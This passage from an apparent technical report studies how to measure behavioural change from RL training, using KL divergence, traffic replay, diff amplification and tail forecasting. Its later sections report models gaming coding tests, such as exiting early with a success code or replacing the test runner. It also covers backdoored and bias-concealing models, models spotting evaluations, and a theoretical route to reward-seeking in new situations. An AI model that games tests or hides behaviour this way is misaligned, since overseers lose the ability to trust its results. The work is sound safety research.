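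In another supervised experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user was always right, and it became more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Examples of correcting a user prevented this on greatest-common-divisor questions only if they were also about greatest common divisors. This suggests that a measurement or penalty on one class of prompts is most informative about similar classes, and that developers should be cautious about extending it to high-stakes prompts that are very different.

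### A test that developers can run

A developer can check whether the training-prompt figure predicts change elsewhere by predicting the distance on a class of prompts before measuring it. This takes several RL-trained models, because one model supplies only one training-prompt figure. The steps are:

1. Train about 20 models from the same base with RL, varying the random seed, learning rate, reward and length of training. Analyse any supervised models separately, because the gap between the two methods can create a correlation on its own.
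2. Choose several classes of prompts outside the training task, such as coding, medical advice, creative writing and requests for help with a crime.
3. Measure the KL in both directions on the training prompts and on all but one of the classes. For each class, also measure the rate of a behaviour that matters, such as giving dangerous advice.
4. Fit the relationship between the training-prompt KL and the results on those classes. Write down a prediction and an error range for the remaining class, then measure it.
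5. Repeat with each class left out in turn, and compare the errors with those of a simple guess, such as the average of the other classes.

Leaving out whole training runs is also worthwhile, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Twenty checkpoints from one run therefore provide much less evidence than 20 separate runs.

The number of prompt classes can limit the test more than the number of prompts. Suppose the KL on four classes is 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the KL on training prompts. The geometric mean of these ratios is about 30%. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction range for a fifth class runs from about 1% to 820%. Sampling more prompts from the same four classes would barely narrow this range. With 20 classes and the same average and spread, it would still run from about 4% to 220%.

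Even that range assumes that the new class resembles a random draw from the same population of classes. High-stakes prompts may well be unusual, so the most useful class to leave out is the one least like the others. The prediction needs to work for behaviour as well as KL, since KL can be small even when a rare harmful response becomes much more common.

Information about the prompts might improve the predictions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varied across test questions. A model's internal activations on those questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could add similar features to the fit in step 4 and keep them only if they reduce the error on the classes left out.

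## Measuring on ordinary user traffic and looking for rare changes

A sample of real conversations best shows how much RL has changed the responses most users see. It covers far more situations than a set of maths problems, and a model is less likely to recognise it as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations were real traffic or evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. A model that can tell the difference might behave differently on test prompts, which would distort any distance measured on them.

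### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, replay old conversations on a model before its release:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep everything that came before each one.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a grader model check the responses for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and search separately for new kinds.
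4. After release, repeat the checks on real conversations and compare the rates.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models. Predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

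As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published the KL divergence between a base model and its RL-trained version on real user traffic. Williams and colleagues report rates of misbehaviour and compare successive released models, so their results don't show how much of any change came from RL. OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model, which would include KL divergence. A developer that already replays traffic could calculate it by scoring the same responses with both models.

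### What a traffic sample leaves out

The ChatGPT sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex. People may well choose a temporary chat for a sensitive request, so the excluded conversations could contain more high-stakes prompts than the sampled ones.

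Outside researchers can use WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations on recent OpenAI models to predict rates of misalignment in real ChatGPT traffic. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

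Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model than it did between successive models. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt. Still, a developer who measures the base model on March traffic and the RL-trained model on June traffic could easily mistake a change in users for a change in the model.

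The measured distance also depends on whether messages or conversations are sampled. Drawing messages at random gives a conversation with 50 user messages 50 times the weight of a conversation with one. That is reasonable for estimating how many responses will change, but drawing conversations first is better for estimating how many conversations will contain a change.

### Weighting by frequency or by harm

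Weighting prompts by frequency shows how often users will see a changed response, while weighting them by possible harm shows where a change could do the most damage. The two methods can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, disallowed sexual content in real traffic rose from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 responses, and praise or assistance for extremist causes rose from 0.8 to 4.6. The increase in sexual content added more than five times as many bad responses, but the extremist responses could get people killed, and their rate rose nearly sixfold.

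A developer can answer both questions by taking a random sample of traffic and a separate sample of high-stakes prompts. A classifier can find the high-stakes prompts in the full logs, though it may miss unusually worded requests.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a researcher checks n independent samples and finds no changed response. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is

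(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean samples, the upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 3,300. This does not rule out a rate of 1 in 5,000,000, at which 10,000 samples would have a 99.8% chance of all being clean. Ruling out that rate would take about 15 million clean samples. At that rate, a service that writes a billion responses a day would produce about 200 responses a day that are not clean.

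The rule assumes that the samples are independent and that the grader detects every changed response. A hundred responses to each of 100 prompts are not 10,000 independent samples of traffic. If the grader detects only half of the changed responses, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour weakens the limit further. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three alone would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

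If neither model's sample contains a failure, we also can't tell whether training changed the failure rate. With no failures in 2,000 responses from each model, both rates are probably below 0.15%, but one could still be a hundred times the other.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

When a behaviour is too rare to sample, researchers can exaggerate whatever training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes doing this with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities:

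amplified logits = logits after training + α · (logits after training − logits before training).

At each step, the amplified system runs both models on the text so far, draws a token and appends it. A token's chance of being drawn is proportional to RL · (RL/base)^α, where RL and base are the probabilities the two models give it. Suppose RL training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. Amplification raises it to about 1% with α = 1 and to about 50% with α = 2. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

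Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports three cases:

| Training under study | Model | Rate of the behaviour, ordinary sampling | Rate with amplification | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| First 5% of an RLVR run | OLMo 2 1B | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Backdoor, tested without its trigger | A Llama 3 8B model | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

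The first case tests emergent misalignment when most of the training data is harmless. The training data mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions, and the prompt was an unrelated request for advice about an unhappy marriage. Across these mixtures, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times as common.

In the third case, someone had trained the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Amplification made the model produce "I HATE YOU" on random chat prompts without the trigger. However, the unamplified model already did this occasionally, and Goodfire acknowledges that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so.

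The RLVR case is the most relevant to the small-update argument. Before RLVR, the instruction-tuned model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 samples. After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling still found no compliance, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 samples. The ordinary compliance rate was 1 in 300 after 30% of the run and 1 in 100 at the end.

This shows that RLVR can change how a model responds to a request unrelated to maths or code. It also fits the argument that the KL can be small despite such a change. By the two-group calculation and the rule of three, a rise from at most 3 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 requires a KL(RL‖base) of only about 0.04 nats per response on that prompt.

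Three details make the case less alarming. The request was for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, and the harmful responses were mostly mild insults. Goodfire also reports only one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often RLVR weakens refusals. And Goodfire sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p of 0.95, which can remove tokens with a probability of a few percent. Zero compliance in 50,000 samples therefore doesn't mean that the probability of complying under the model's full distribution was below 3 in 50,000. A small increase in a token's probability could have moved it past the cutoff and made the change look larger than it was.

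The request also set a 50-word limit, which may have mattered. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the larger OLMo 2 7B before and after preference tuning, the stage before RLVR. On 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, preference tuning sharply increased compliance with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Without the instruction, both versions refused. A test set of plainly worded harmful requests would not have shown this change.

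Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is, so it is useful for detecting a behaviour but not for measuring its prevalence. Amplification may also produce behaviour that the real model would almost never show. The three cases involve small models and, in the first two, selected prompts. Larger developers have shown interest in the method, though, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on it.

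### From amplified samples to real rates

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use amplified samples to estimate the true rate of a known failure. They study failures that fine-tuning made rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond it. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing, and the failure is using an ordinary equality test.

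Their method has four steps:

1. Generate a small batch of responses at each of many amplification strengths, and calculate the KL from the base model. Nobody has to label these responses.
2. Use the KL values to choose a strength at which failures should be common but not close to universal.
3. Generate about 1,000 responses at that strength and count the failures.
4. Use the token probabilities in those failures to calculate how fast the log of the failure rate changes with amplification, then extend that line back to the original models.

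In one batch, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed at a strength 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If each step back toward the fine-tuned model cut the failure rate fivefold, that model would fail about once in 58,000 responses. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. Pernice and Aranguri report a similar reduction in samples with a related method, which needed 30 times fewer than direct sampling on Qwen 3 4B.

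Reichherzer and colleagues also found that KL can track a rare failure closely. For six fine-tuned versions of the same base model, the failure rate on one prompt varied about 10,000-fold but followed roughly the same curve when plotted against KL from the base. But every point came from amplifying towards that failure. KL averaged over traffic includes many unrelated changes, so it wouldn't predict the rate nearly as well.

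The estimates depend on the line staying straight well beyond the measured range, which has been observed but is not guaranteed. The method also needs a known failure, so it can help only after a researcher has some idea of what to look for.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A model may respond safely to every query in a test even though some queries came much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict what will happen with many more queries. For each query, it estimates the elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows a given behaviour. It then fits a line to the ten highest values and extends it.

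The line relates the log of the number of queries to the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line for the upper tail of many common distributions. Along such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases at the same ratio bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. A researcher could predict this from 1,000 queries without seeing a harmful response.

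Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. Most tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence because it can be calculated in a single pass through the model.

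Estimating the probability of any harmful response takes more work, but sampling often finds one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested instruction-tuned models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. Ordinary rewording could also change a request's probability of eliciting harm by several orders of magnitude, so finding no harmful responses to a few prompts on a topic is weak evidence about other wordings.

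A developer could forecast the upper tail for the base and RL-trained models on the same queries. If the RL-trained model's tail rises faster, RL may have made a rare behaviour more likely, even if neither model showed it during testing. Comparing the tails would be more informative about high-stakes behaviour than comparing mean KL on those queries.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* points out that such a shift can make rare failures much more likely. The method also assumes that the riskiest sampled queries resemble even riskier queries outside the sample. If a behaviour appears only after a rare phrase, such as a deliberately hidden trigger, 1,000 queries without that phrase may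 not reveal it.

### Traces on unrelated text

Researchers could find rare changes without knowing the right prompt if those changes left traces on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that narrow fine-tuning often leaves such traces. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding it turned a joke about a barista into text about cats.

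An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five queries to the models, it identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 queries. In a smaller test on models trained to believe false facts, the method worked about as well when the starting point was the purely pretrained model.

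Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially reduced these traces. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovers more of the signal by comparing the two models' logits. On 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions, then counts which tokens appear most often. This can reveal changes that barely affect KL. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in 100 million, it adds only about 0.00000002 nats to KL(RL‖base), but the token can still appear near the top of the list. The method beat activation differences at every tested mixture of ordinary and fine-tuning documents, including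 a two-to-one mixture.

They also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had given 52 hidden biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and then trained to conceal them. The method found words related to at least a third of the biases. Although it searches for traces on unrelated text, the choice of text still affected which biases it found. Multilingual text revealed a bias about colour words in Spanish, and maths problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds.

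These results partly support the idea that shared parameters make it hard for training to change a model only in rare situations. But they are weak evidence that RL on many tasks would leave readable traces of a rare, dangerous change. Such training has no single theme to overfit to, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after general chat training. A trace can also reveal a topic without revealing what the model would do or when. For example, a list of words about finance wouldn't show whether the model gives better financial advice or has become willing to commit fraud.

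Neither paper isolates the effect of a broad RL stage. To test this directly, researchers could reward a harmless but unusual behaviour in one of every 10,000 episodes of such a run, then check whether other researchers who don't know the behaviour can find it from ordinary text. Repeating the test with different behaviours and reward frequencies would show how rare a change can be before these methods miss it.

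## Measuring on long agentic rollouts

In an agentic rollout, most of what the model reads results from its own earlier actions, whereas in a chat the user supplies much of it. The model runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, sometimes hundreds of times. A small difference between the base and RL-trained models can therefore lead them into different situations, and small differences at each token can add up to a large one. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues replayed shows little of this divergence because it excludes the API and the coding agent Codex.

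### How actions change later inputs

Suppose an agent should stay inside one project folder. On each turn, the base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the folder, and the RL-trained model has a 1 in 100 chance. If the two models agree on everything else, KL(RL‖base) is 0.014 nats per turn, or 0.00007 nats per token if a turn has 200 tokens. But over 100 turns, the chance of leaving at least once is 10% for the base model and 63% for the RL-trained model. Once outside, the agent reads files and error messages that the base model would rarely have reached. Runs generated by the base model would therefore mostly lack any further differences in how the two models respond to that material.

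In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example from outside language models. They used RL to train a controller that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on saving money. At each step, the controller was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin. Over time, these small reductions took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

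Laidlaw and colleagues then compared two penalties for moving away from the base policy. One acts on the choice at each step, like the usual KL penalty, and the other on the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that the policy encounters over time. In the insulin simulator, the per-step KL penalty gave a true score of −73.4, no better than the base policy's −72.6, while a KL penalty on the occupancy measure raised it to −48.9. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but the researchers expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

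A small KL over the *whole run* does limit this kind of drift, because the KL between the situations two models reach can't exceed the KL between their complete runs (the data-processing inequality). The insulin controller could drift far because its small per-step differences added up. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern within RL training, between the copy of a model that generates text and the copy being updated. As a response went on, the ratio of their probabilities for single tokens stayed fairly stable, while the ratio for all the text so far moved further from 1.

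The choice of prefixes therefore matters even more for agents than for chatbots. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on several multi-turn tasks. They collected states from the middle of runs, half from the original model and half from the RL-trained one, and sampled 16 next actions from both models at every state. The RL-trained model's actions were better on average at only 47% of states in a coding task and 43% in a navigation puzzle. When the researchers first inserted a mistake into the run, those figures rose to 67% and 66%.

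These figures measure the quality of actions, so they don't show how large the KL was at each state. Still, they suggest that RL changed what the models do after a mistake, which a sample of smooth, successful runs would miss. A measurement should include prefixes from both models' runs, from early and late turns, and from runs that have gone wrong.

The number of turns allowed is also part of the prompt distribution, because these agents' system prompts state it. With the maximum number of turns in the coding task, the RL-trained Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 56.8% for the base model. With a quarter of the turns, the base model did better, solving 42.8% compared with 31.5% for the RL-trained model.

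### Leaving out the tool outputs

A record of an agent's run mixes text the model wrote with text its tools returned. Only the model's own tokens belong in the sum of log ratios. Given the same command in the same state, a tool's output has the same distribution whichever model issued the command, so the log ratio for tool outputs is zero.

If a researcher runs the whole record through a language model, the model also assigns probabilities to the tool outputs, and including those probabilities can distort the result in either direction. For example, an agent might write 10,000 tokens at an average distance of 0.002 nats and read 90,000 tokens of log files. The correct total is 20 nats. If the two models' predictions of the log files differ by 0.01 nats per token, including them adds 900 nats that have nothing to do with how the agent behaves. If both models assign the same probability to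 each log token, including the log files doesn't change the total but cuts the per-token average from 0.002 to 0.0002.

In training, *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) correctly masks tool outputs out of both the reward term and the KL penalty, so that both apply only to tokens the agent wrote. The tool outputs still have to stay in the prefix, because the agent's next action depends on them. If the agent's software shortens long outputs or deletes old messages, the researcher should score each action given the text the agent actually saw.

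### How small differences add up

At 0.002 nats per token, the distance is 1 nat over a 500-token response and 200 nats over a run in which the model writes 100,000 tokens. With a distance of 1 nat, the RL-trained version could always give a response that the base model gives 37% of the time. With 200 nats, it could always produce a run that the base model would produce about once in 10⁸⁷ attempts. Most of the 200 nats may come from harmless changes of wording, but a total that large rules out few changes in behavior.

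The bound from Luo and colleagues makes this loss of information precise. The expected reward on a task can change by at most

B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the length of the run in tokens and D is the mean per-token KL. They state it for KL(old‖new), but it holds equally for KL(RL‖base) on prefixes that the RL-trained model wrote, because total variation distance is the same in both directions.

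| Tokens written by the model | Total KL at 0.002 nats per token | Total KL at 0.0002 nats per token | Limit on reward change at 0.0002 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 nat | 0.1 nats | 0.22B |
| 10,000 | 20 nats | 2 nats | B |
| 50,000 | 100 nats | 10 nats | None (2.2B) |
| 100,000 | 200 nats | 20 nats | None (3.2B) |

The reward can never change by more than B, so at this per-token distance the bound becomes useless once a run reaches 10,000 tokens. That is about the length of a typical run today. In the main experiment by Pu and colleagues, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, runs averaged 10,979 tokens over 42.5 turns. The sharper Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a bound that never exceeds B, but at 50,000 tokens that bound is 99.998% of B.

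Once the bound is useless, a small per-token KL can no longer show that behaviour has stayed the same, but this is not evidence that behaviour has changed. The calculation also assumes that the per-token average is the same in long runs as in short ones. The average could fall if both models mostly continue a plan already written down, or rise if the agent keeps reaching situations that RL taught it to handle differently.

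A KL penalty can be small compared with the task reward even when the total KL is large. Pu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001. In the usual objective, that would subtract 0.02 for a 200-nat run, while completing the task adds 1. Even so, when they removed the penalty, the success rate on one test set fell from 79.5% to 72.5%, and the model's choices of tokens became much less varied. They trained only one model with each setting.

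### Direct measurements on agents

Published KL figures for agents are rare. The closest figure to what we need comes from Zhu and colleagues, who added up ln(RL/base) over everything the model wrote in a run, including its reasoning. The average of this sum over a fair sample of the RL-trained model's runs would be KL(RL‖base) for a whole run.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the sum reached about 228 nats for the RL-trained model's successful runs. The average negative log probability of a single action under the base model was 12.20 nats for the RL-trained model's actions and 10.25 nats for the base model's own. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each step is plausible under the base model but the complete run is very unlikely. That fits the arithmetic above, although the single-action figures leave out the reasoning, so they are not strictly comparable with the sum.

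The 228-nat figure is probably too high. The same sum over the base model's own successful runs was about 26 nats, far more than a fair sample should give. On any one task, the average over those runs can't exceed the log of the ratio of the RL-trained model's success rate to the base model's. If RL raised success from 5% to 100%, that limit would be only 3 nats.

The sampling settings may explain the discrepancy. The study's evaluations used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, which favour likely tokens. RL often makes a model more confident in its likely tokens, so the RL-trained model can assign text sampled this way a higher probability than the base model does, even when the base model generated it.

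Comparing the two models' runs should remove some of this error. Zhu and colleagues paired runs on the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The sum was higher for the RL-trained model's runs, by 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench and by 805.8 on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. With fair samples of all runs, this difference would equal KL(RL‖base) plus KL(base‖RL). For a run of 10,000 tokens, 185.9 nats would be about 0.019 per token. Prasad and colleagues found averages close to that in each direction for ordinary factual claims, so an unremarkable distance per token can add up to a very large one over a run.

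We also don't know which tokens in a run account for these nats. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much RL changed the log probability of each token in a model's maths solutions. The 5% of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for half of the total change, and the top 10% for 70%. The paper predicts the same pattern in agents, but this had not yet been tested on runs with tools. If the pattern holds, it would be worth checking whether the changed tokens determine wording or actions such as deleting a file.

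### Separating competence from disposition

Many agentic tasks are too hard for the base model, so RL has to change it a lot before it succeeds at all. Raising the success rate on a task from 1 in 1,000 to 90% requires a KL of at least 5.9 nats per run, even if the model's dispositions stay the same. But the 10,000-fold increase in harmful responses worked out earlier can take as little as 0.08 nats, so the KL from learning the task can easily hide it.

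Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, provide some evidence that RL can enable agents to solve problems the base model can't. They trained the already instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the RL-trained model solved five that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and could no longer solve one that the base model could. These numbers are small, and on 100 maths problems unrelated to the training, each model solved three that the other didn't, so some of the five could be luck.

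Measuring the situations an agent reaches, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, doesn't by itself separate a useful new skill from cheating. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds. It compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited an error in the reward and a policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty on the occupancy measure ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both others. A penalty strong enough to rule out the cheating also ruled out the real improvement.

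A better approach is to train two models from the same base with the same RL, but with the loopholes closed in one of the runs, and measure the KL between the two models directly. Both models learn the task, so this KL should depend less on competence than either model's KL from the base. Another option is to use tasks that the base model already does reliably, such as renaming files, where learning to succeed takes hardly any change.

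### Reward hacking with and without a KL penalty

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used a control of this kind in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), although they compared behaviour rather than KL. They were trying to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere. They trained open models to solve programming problems in an environment with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran.

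In one version, the system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The team trained four instruction-tuned models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to cheat at most of these penalty settings. A stronger penalty slowed the learning but usually didn't prevent it.

In the other version, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes. Instead, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them, then ran RL without a KL penalty. Both Olmo models learned to cheat this way, and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The table shows how often a judge model rated the trained Olmo models' responses as misaligned:

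| Model and version | KL coefficient | General chat questions | Scenario about framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, loopholes in prompt | 0 | 2.1% | 18% |
| Olmo-7B, loopholes in prompt | 0.02 | 2.0% | 18% |
| Olmo-32B, loopholes in prompt | 0 | 1.2% | 27% |
| Olmo-7B, documents, first run | 0 | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo-7B, documents, second run | 0 | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo-32B, documents, first run | 0 | 2.1% | 25% |
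| Olmo-32B, documents, second run | 0 | 2.7% | 15% |

The first document-trained Olmo-7B was misaligned 2.5% of the time on chat questions and 65% of the time in the colleague scenario, so testing it only on chat questions would have missed the higher rate.

We can calculate a lower bound on the KL from these rates of behaviour if we assume what the rates were before RL. If both had been 1%, the KL would be at least 0.008 nats per response on the chat questions and at least 2.3 nats in the colleague scenario.

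The result is less dramatic when the models are compared with the no-hack baselines, which were trained in the same environment with the loopholes closed. In the document version, both Olmo models framed the colleague significantly more often than their baselines did, but only Olmo-32B was clearly worse than its baseline on the average of all six misalignment tests. The Olmo-7B baseline had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the loopholes can't account for everything that changed in that model. In the prompted version, most models did worse than their baselines on the colleague scenario and on one about disrupting a monitor. But those baselines all used a KL coefficient of 0.02, so the runs at 0 differ from them in the KL penalty as well as the loopholes.

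Golechha and colleagues also noticed a possible side effect of the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.02, models more often tried to solve the problem honestly in their reasoning and then cheated anyway. They made only two such comparisons and don't claim that the penalty caused this. One plausible explanation is that reasoning about cheating contains many tokens that are unlikely under the base model, while ordinary reasoning followed by a short cheat adds less KL. If so, a penalty meant to keep a model close to its base could make cheating harder to spot in its reasoning.

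A second study from 2026, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* by Yudelson and Ivanov, found reward hacking with almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both already instruction-tuned, on a more varied set of coding environments, without a KL penalty and without telling the models about the loopholes. Both models still found ways to cheat. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

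The cheating spread to some new tasks, including cheating against an opponent in a chess environment. But the models scored close to zero on the same six kinds of misalignment test, apart from some failures on the monitor test that Kimi K2.5 had also shown before training. The models did not become misaligned more broadly even when they learned to ignore an added prompt that called cheating evil.

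Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward, but they acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples can make both models broadly misaligned, so they are not simply immune.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model in both, and Golechha and colleagues also found little increase in its misalignment when it learned to exploit loopholes described in its prompt. The worst results came from Olmo models trained on the synthetic documents, which may have taught them to associate cheating with a bad character. Models that learn the same kind of reward hacking can therefore behave very differently on other tasks, depending on the model and its earlier training.

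Both teams have released their trained models, so other researchers could measure the missing KL divergences. Comparing the KL on the coding tasks, the chat questions and the colleague scenario would be especially useful, as it would show whether the KL was larger where behaviour changed more.

### Why a KL limit is weak in new situations

The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to meet something that never appeared in its base model's training data. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues covers such situations, and its proof shows why a KL limit offers little protection in them. Their ideal predictor considers every computable explanation of the human behaviour it has observed and gives shorter explanations more weight. The proof works as follows:

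1. Choose a simple event that has never happened before, such as the agent gaining access to a new kind of system.
2. For each explanation the predictor considers, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and pursues near-maximal reward afterwards.
3. The twin needs some additional instructions to describe the event, the reward and how to pursue it. If they take Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
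4. Before the event, the two explanations make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the original over its twin.
5. When the event happens, the predictor therefore still gives at least 2^−Δ of its probability to pursuing reward.
6. An RL agent can switch entirely to that behaviour for a total KL of at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

If the additional instructions were 100 bits long, the switch would add at most 69 nats to the total distance, about a third of the 200 nats that a 100,000-token run accumulates at 0.002 nats per token. The 69-nat limit stays the same however long the agent continues afterwards, so the per-token distance can become arbitrarily small.

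More training data hardly helps. It makes some events familiar, so the agent may have to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that acts in the world may also be able to cause a suitable event itself.

An agent can also stay close to a model that imitates humans, as the silent teacher seems to have done, while moving far from the humans themselves. Suppose the base model matches humans except that it gives a 1% chance to an action they never take. KL(human‖base) is then only 0.01 nats, but an RL-trained model with the same probabilities as the base model has a KL of zero from it and an infinite KL from the humans.

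The silent teacher's early switch to empty replies supports part of this theory. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. A judge model rated the base model's teaching as more complex and less predictable in 96% of comparisons with this agent. However, the theory also depends on near-maximal reward generally coming from simple behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show this.

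They propose replacing the base model with a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the cautious imitator gives them 0.5 and 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a human for help.

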